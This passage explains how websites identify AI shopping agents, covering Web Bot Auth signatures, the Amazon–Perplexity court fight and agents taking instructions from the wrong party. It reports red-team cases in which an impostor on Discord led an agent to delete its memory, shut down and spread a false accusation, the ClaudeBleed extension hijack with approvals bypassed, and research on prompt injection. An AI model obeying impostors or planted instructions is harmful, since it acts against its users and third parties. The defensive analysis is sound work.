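The first two lines ask shop.example for the page, as any browser would. Signature-Agent gives the address where the company publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, here the name of the shop's site ("@authority") and the address of the keys. It also records when the agent signed, when the signature expires (here, an hour later) and the fingerprint of the key. The last line is the signature.

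The shop's software then checks the request:

1. It looks for a stored copy of the keys from assistant.example. If it has none, it fetches the list over HTTPS from a fixed location on that site.
2. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches the one in the request.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and checks the signature with the public key.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.
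5. If everything matches, it attributes the request to assistant.example and applies whatever rules the shop has for that agent.

The shop must store each key together with the address it came from. If it looked up keys by fingerprint alone, a thief could publish a key at thief.example and visit the shop so that it stores the key. The thief could then sign another request with that key but name assistant.example as the source. The shop would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to assistant.example, whose owner could neither detect nor stop this.

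Sometimes the shop cannot fetch the keys, perhaps because assistant.example is down. Meunier and Major call such a request "unverified" and advise sites not to treat it as either genuine or forged. The shop must then rely on the older kinds of evidence.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key for a public key published at assistant.example signed the listed parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent. A thief could register assistant-shopping.example, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If the shop blocked that domain, the thief could register another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents from one visit to the next.

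The signature also does not show that the agent is behaving well. An agent misled by a prompt injection still signs its requests.

The shop also cannot tell whether a customer authorised the request, because the draft does not cover delegation. A shop that wants proof of delegation needs another mechanism, such as AP2's payment mandates. Adding a second signature does not prove delegation either. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and sends it through a remote browser, which adds its own signature covering the agent's. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

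### Copied signatures

The signature in the sample request covers the name of the shop's site but not the page, the type of request or anything the agent submits. Anyone who sees the request can therefore reuse the signature on other requests to the same shop until it expires, which engineers call replay. HTTPS hides the request from strangers on the network, but someone running the agent on their own computer could copy the signature, and so could a dishonest contractor handling the shop's traffic. Either could then flood the shop with requests that appear to come from assistant.example. The copied signature would not work at another shop because it covers this shop's site name.

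Meunier and Major recommend that a signature expire within 24 hours. That limits the damage, but a program can send many requests in a day. The agent can limit the signature to one page and one type of request by including both in the signed parts. The shop can also ask for a signature that includes a number it will accept only once.

The signature protects what the agent submits only if it covers a hash of the submission. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and because an agent would have to hold a long submission in memory to hash it before sending. But an order for a kettle would normally include the product and delivery address in a submitted form, so a minimal signature would not cover the details the customer cares about most.

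If someone steals the private key itself, the company can remove the matching public key from its list. But a shop may keep accepting requests signed with the stolen key until its stored copy of the list expires, which takes a day in one of the draft's examples.

### How this differs from an HTTPS certificate

When a browser connects to bank.com, the bank's certificate helps the browser check which site it has reached. Web Bot Auth works in the other direction, helping a website check which agent sent a request.

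| | HTTPS certificate | Web Bot Auth signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns what | The browser learns which site it has reached | The site learns which address publishes the agent's key |
| Who vouches for the key | An outside company that has checked who controls the domain | The agent's own site |
| What it protects | Everything that passes over the connection | Only the parts of the request on the list |
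| Whether a thief can reuse a recording | No, because each new connection needs fresh proof | Yes, at the same site until the signature expires |

The signature also relies on a certificate, because the shop fetches the agent's keys over HTTPS. It knows the keys came from assistant.example only because that site has a valid certificate. Both methods have the same weakness as the address bar, since a thief can own a misleading domain name and prove that ownership.

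Software reads the signature, so a shop can check whether "assistant.example" exactly matches an address on its list of known agents. The shop still has to put the right addresses on the list.

### Who signs, and who might not want to

Some agents already sign their requests. The draft mentions deployments that still send an older form of the Signature-Agent line, and its history lists software for signing or checking requests in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. But most requests on the web carry no signature, so a shop that blocked every unsigned request would turn away nearly all its customers.

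For the same reason, a shop learns nothing from a missing signature. The sender could be a person, an agent whose maker has not adopted the protocol, or a thief's program posing as a person. Meunier and Major say that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, although it cannot stop them.

Signing requests suits an agent that runs on its maker's servers, because the private key can stay there. It is harder for an agent that runs in the customer's browser. If every copy of the browser contained the same key, anyone could extract it and sign as the company. The company could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but it would then need to know at least which sites the agent was visiting.

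A signature reveals less about a user when more people share the key. If a million customers use one company's agent, the signature identifies the company to a site but not the customer. Someone who runs a personal agent from their own domain would be recognisable at every site the agent visited. Meunier and Major therefore advise using keys that represent a company or a role rather than a particular person. Their own example, however, places Alice's agent at agent.alice.example, which would identify a real Alice. They accept that agents meant to stay anonymous should not use the protocol.

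### Amazon's complaint and the first injunction

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for users. In late 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop using the assistant to buy goods on Amazon's site. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

Amazon sued Perplexity in November, complaining that the Comet assistant appeared to its servers as ordinary Google Chrome, so Amazon could not tell when an agent was shopping. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) says Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and refusing to stop when asked. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon also argued it had needed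 to build new detection systems to filter out Comet's automated traffic.

The main law in the case was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Comet's users had Amazon accounts and were allowed to shop there, so the court had to decide whether their permission also covered Perplexity.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a case about a company that kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. On this reasoning, the users' consent was not enough to authorize Perplexity's access once Amazon sent its letter. Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy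 the Amazon data its agents had collected.

Perplexity objected that any platform could then shut out other companies' agents, whatever its users wanted. It also described the lawsuit as an attempt to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the injunction in March, before it took effect.

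### The question before the appeals court

The two sides disagreed more about how to describe the assistant than about how it worked. When a customer asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site, according to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

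Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in a saved address or card number for its user. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser feature does not take directions from its maker's servers, so the assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's. The law firm ZwillGen sets out both arguments. Amazon had a point about control, because Perplexity's servers chose the steps. But the customer had chosen the task, and the requests to Amazon came from the customer's computer.

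At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Tung thought much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Stockopedia also reports that Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute signed the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which urged the court to reverse Chesney's order. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which also supported Perplexity.

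### The ruling of 4 August 2026

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says this was the first time a federal appeals court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The judges decided that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They reached the same conclusion under a similar California law.

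McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main steps of the opinion. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the judges read this word to mean a person or an organisation. However advanced the assistant was, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." They distinguished *Power Ventures* because here the users reached Amazon through their own computers, with the assistant as their tool.

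The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

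The decision concerned a temporary order, not a final judgment. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the evidence they had about Comet and Amazon. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions, for example if those actions harmed someone. In a footnote, they wrote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. They therefore did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself, or whether a shop may refuse one that does.

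In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says courts may have to examine how much a company helps its agent's users, because beyond some level of help the company could legally count as the one acting. Nobody yet knows what that level is. Goldman adds that if the users are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might try to sue them instead.

Goldman warns that if every site could set legally binding conditions on access, people might break them by accident during ordinary browsing. But Goldman also notes that Amazon had clearly said it did not want these agents, and that site owners need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks.

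### Amazon turns to its terms of service

On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026), it argued that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and "potentially destructive AI agents". It also argued that the judges had failed to defer to the lower court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September.

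Ten days later, Amazon began to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant, and cited security, privacy and transparency as reasons for the block. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to.

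Amazon's complaints about Muse resemble those about Comet. Constantin (2026) lists them in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*: Meta did not tell Amazon that Muse would visit the shop, Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and it appears to capture and store customers' sign-in details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage. This could be true even if Amazon is right that Muse stores sign-in details.

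On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon proves this, it could matter a good deal, because the August ruling applied only to the evidence then before the judges. Constantin notes that Amazon was now relying on contract law rather than anti-hacking law, both in this complaint and in its block on Muse. The court's footnote had left this route open. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

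### Different answers to who acted

Suppose a Comet user asks the assistant to buy a kettle on Amazon. Several kinds of evidence could help identify who placed the order, but they do not all point to the same party.

| Evidence | Who appears to have acted |
|---|---|
| The Amazon account | The customer |
| The User-Agent text, as Amazon described it | Someone using Google Chrome |
| The network address | Someone on the customer's internet connection |
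| A Web Bot Auth signature, if Perplexity added one | A program using Perplexity's key |
| The Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA | The customer, using a tool |

The assistant is the acting principal here, acting for the customer. The court did not need to distinguish between the two, because it was deciding who could be liable under one law, and the assistant could not be. A signature could have shown Amazon that Comet's assistant sent the request, but the judges could still have decided that the customer accessed the site.

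The two answers can also differ when something goes wrong. If a prompt injection makes the assistant order ten kettles instead of one, a signature would correctly attribute the order to the assistant. On the court's reasoning, the customer would presumably still be the one who had accessed Amazon, even though they never wanted the extra kettles. Who should pay for them is a separate legal question that the court did not decide.

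The legal answer might be different for an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers, though the customer might notice no difference between the two agents. The requests would come from the maker's computers, so the maker would find it harder to argue that the customer had accessed the shop.

### Whether agents should have to identify themselves

Amazon's spokesperson said that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which have to deal with restaurants. The two demands are separate, and the case for openness is stronger. A shop that can recognise an agent can slow it down when it loads too many pages, or trace a fault to the company responsible. A bank could let an agent read a balance but ask the customer to approve every payment with a passkey. Honest agents would also benefit, because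 a thief's program could not impersonate them so easily.

The second demand would give the shop a veto, and identification makes that veto easier to use. Amazon had to build systems to detect Comet, but it could block a signed agent by adding one address to a list. Amazon has commercial reasons to block agents. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS, and an agent that goes straight to a product may bypass the advertisements. Customers who want an agent to compare prices for them have an interest in keeping it unblocked.

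Web Bot Auth removes one barrier for small companies, because any agent with a website can publish a key without asking permission. But a shop can still choose to accept only agents it already knows, so it could turn away a new company's agent even after the company has proved its address.

Identification could also change what a website shows an agent. Meunier and Major include providing different content to bots among the protocol's uses. A shop might send agents a simpler page that loads faster, or show them a higher price. A customer who never opens the page would have trouble noticing the difference.

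A rule requiring agents to sign their requests would not identify agents whose makers ignore it. A company that expects its agent to be blocked has a reason to keep making it look like Chrome, as long as it can do so without being caught. Companies would be more willing to sign if the law limited the grounds on which a shop could refuse a customer's agent, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether it does, and Amazon currently sets its own grounds in its terms of service.

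## When someone other than the user instructs the genuine agent

An icon in the browser can show a customer that Gemini is at work, and a signature can show a shop which company's agent sent a request. Neither shows whose instructions the agent is following. If a thief manages to instruct the customer's agent, the label naming the agent is still correct, and the customer has no reason to doubt it.

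### An impostor on Discord

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. They had email accounts, could run commands and delete files, and talked to people on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it, but other people could also send it messages.

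One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris and used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord users can change their display names, but each account keeps a permanent user ID. Ash checked the ID, saw that it did not match the new name, and refused again.

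The impostor next opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash had no access in that channel to the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person. It accepted the impostor as Chris based only on the display name and the tone of the messages. On the impostor's orders, it began a system shutdown and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people. The impostor also renamed the agent and reassigned its administrative access.

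A researcher later used the same method to make Ash spread a false accusation against an invented person. Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Within minutes, recipients were asking about the email. It came from Ash's real account, so anyone who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong.

Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, so the attack can work on an agent that has just resisted it. But Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how common they were or how often this attack would succeed.

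### Display names and user IDs

A display name is like the title in a browser tab, because the account holder writes it and nobody checks it. A user ID is more like an origin. The platform assigns it, and an impostor cannot change it.

Ash presumably received the user ID in both channels. In the first, the conversation had already linked that ID to someone other than Chris. In the second, Ash seems to have had no record of Chris's ID to compare it with. A password manager, by contrast, has the bank's origin on record.

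Shapira and colleagues suggest a similar fix, which is to put the owner's user ID in Ash's standing instructions so that the agent could check it in any channel. They consider this only a partial remedy, because a Discord ID doesn't help when someone writes by email, and some services may not offer a stable identifier.

The fix has two other weaknesses. OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files, so an attacker who deceives the agent once could have it replace Chris's ID with another. The language model would also still compare the IDs, and someone could try to persuade it to accept the wrong one. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) examines what happens when a user claims to be a model's developer, the model replies that it cannot verify this, and the user asks it to try by setting its own questions. If the model then declares the user verified, its only new evidence is text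 from the same conversation. The paper concludes that an application must never grant permission to use tools based on such a judgement.

It would be safer if the program that connects Discord to Ash compared the IDs before the model read the message, and blocked shutdowns and file deletions requested from any other account. The impostor would then have failed in both channels, however convincing the messages were.

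Even this would not help if a thief took over Chris's real account. In another of the study's tests, two agents received an email suggesting that an attacker had compromised a Discord account they trusted. They correctly judged the email fraudulent, but they relied on that same Discord account to confirm it. If the email had been true, the attacker could have sent the confirmation.

### ClaudeBleed: the right page and the wrong sender

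Ash relied on a name that anyone could choose. In the ClaudeBleed flaw, the software relied on a genuine origin but still treated a stranger's command as the user's.

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, accepted messages from Anthropic's own site, claude.ai. In May 2026 the browser security company LayerX reported that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could send it commands through that site. The other extension added code to the page, and commands from that code arrived with claude.ai as their origin. Claude in Chrome checked the origin but not which program had sent the command.

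In LayerX's tests, Claude used the user's signed-in accounts to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and take source code from a private GitHub project. LayerX calls Claude a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who should not have it.

The browser identified the origin correctly, but an origin does not show which party within a site caused a message. A message from claude.ai could result from the user's click, from Anthropic's code or from code that another extension had added, and the user had asked for it only in the first case. To tell these cases apart, Claude in Chrome needed evidence of something the user had done, such as typing a request in a panel that other extensions could not reach.

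Claude normally asked the user before a sensitive action, but LayerX found that software could answer in the user's place. The extension did not tie an approval to a particular action, so a general "yes" could count as consent to whatever came next. LayerX recommended single-use approvals, each tied to one action, and signed messages that identify the sender.

### Anthropic's response

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem from an earlier report and would remove the affected code in a coming release. The release of 6 May kept that code but added approval requests. LayerX got around them by switching Claude to a mode in which it acts without asking. The user received no notice of the switch, according to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover*. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s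 Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack* reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so other extensions could no longer write their own commands through that route. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a real improvement, but in July it confirmed Manifold Security's finding that the extension still treated a script's click as the user's own. Another extension could therefore start one of the nine tasks, three of which involved the user's email, documents or calendar. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report as part of ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News found no patch or public response by 14 July.

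A similar flaw appeared in another product in November. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to Claude's desktop app, accepted commands from a signed-in claude.ai page as the user's own. It also reports that Anthropic told the researchers it would retire the feature.

### Prompt injection forges no identity

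In a prompt injection, the agent may have a correct record of where every message came from. Suppose the customer of bank.com asks Claude to summarise the day's email, and one message contains the thief's instructions. The request came from the customer, and the software correctly records the thief's message as an email. Even so, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns users that Claude "may interpret these malicious instructions as legitimate requests from you."

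Ash had this weakness too. A researcher who was not its owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of these, Ash tried to make other agents shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Shapira and colleagues do not report that this researcher posed as Chris. Checking user IDs would not have exposed the added rules, because Ash read them in a document it had agreed to follow.

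| Case | What the system got wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The impostor on Discord | It accepted a false name | A permanent ID that software compares |
| ClaudeBleed | It treated a genuine origin as proof of the user's request | Evidence of the user's own click or typing |
| Prompt injection | It treated material to read as an order to follow | Checks on what the agent does after reading |

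The agent's name would have been correct in all three cases. The remedies for one case also don't work well in the others. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* described a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match, much like the alignment critic in Chrome. This is a sensible defence against an instruction hidden in an email. But if another extension has forged the original request, the harmful action matches it, and the classifier may not block it.

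Defenses against prompt injection have done well in testing. Without further safeguards, attacks that reached the model in Anthropic's current test succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the newer Opus 5. With the classifier and a scan of incoming content, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. These figures cover only attacks that testers had already devised, and Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target.

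### How a model tells who is speaking

A language model reads a single stream of text, in which tags mark each part as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. An attacker can write a web page in any style but normally cannot change these tags, so they are the nearest thing in the stream to an origin.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether tags or the way text sounds matters more. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise each tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but carried a tool's tag. In four open-weight models, the classifier rated this text 76% to 88% likely to be a user's, and never more than 20% likely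 to come from a tool.

The models made the same mistake as a bank customer who looks at the logo and ignores the address. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file by planting a command in a web page. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like a user's words, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like them. The models were most confused by planted texts with a statement that they came from the user. The classifier results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the sources better.

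### Showing where an instruction came from

An interface would therefore have to show the source of the current instruction as well as the agent's name. In the kettle example, where a thief's comment on a review site changes the delivery address, Chrome might display this before the order:

> Gemini will send this order to 14 Mill Lane. The address comes from a comment on reviews.example.

A customer who read this would probably stop. To produce it, the browser has to determine which inputs caused the action and where those inputs came from. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a function for each. For an action a, I(a) gives the inputs that served as instructions for it, and for each input x, L(x) gives its sources. The interface would need to display L(x) for every x in I(a).

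The browser can work out much of L because it tracks which page each piece of text came from. This information is easily lost when the agent summarises a page or saves a note. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested requests planted in an agent's memory. All ten model services carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. The paper argues for enforcing limits outside the model, since a model cannot tell from a stored note whether a claim of authority in it is genuine.

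The function I is much harder to approximate. The model calculates its next action from all the text at once, and its output doesn't show which sentence decided that action. The agent's explanation would be no more reliable than a work log it had written. Siu and colleagues present both functions as ideals that real systems can only approximate.

The browser also cannot block every outside instruction, because users often want agents to follow one. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that should follow a recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F, but not its instruction to buy the ingredients with a particular card. They class the card instruction as a violation even though paying serves the user's task. Yet their final formula accepts an outside instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would accept the card instruction. The formula would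 need another rule reserving some choices, such as how to pay, for the user alone.

A browser could approximate I by listing every source the agent had read before it acted. For a purchase that involved thirty pages, the list would be accurate but almost useless. The browser could also search those pages for the exact details the agent is about to submit. This search would catch a delivery address copied from a comment, but not a review that had persuaded the agent to choose a worse kettle, because the order might not contain any words from the review.
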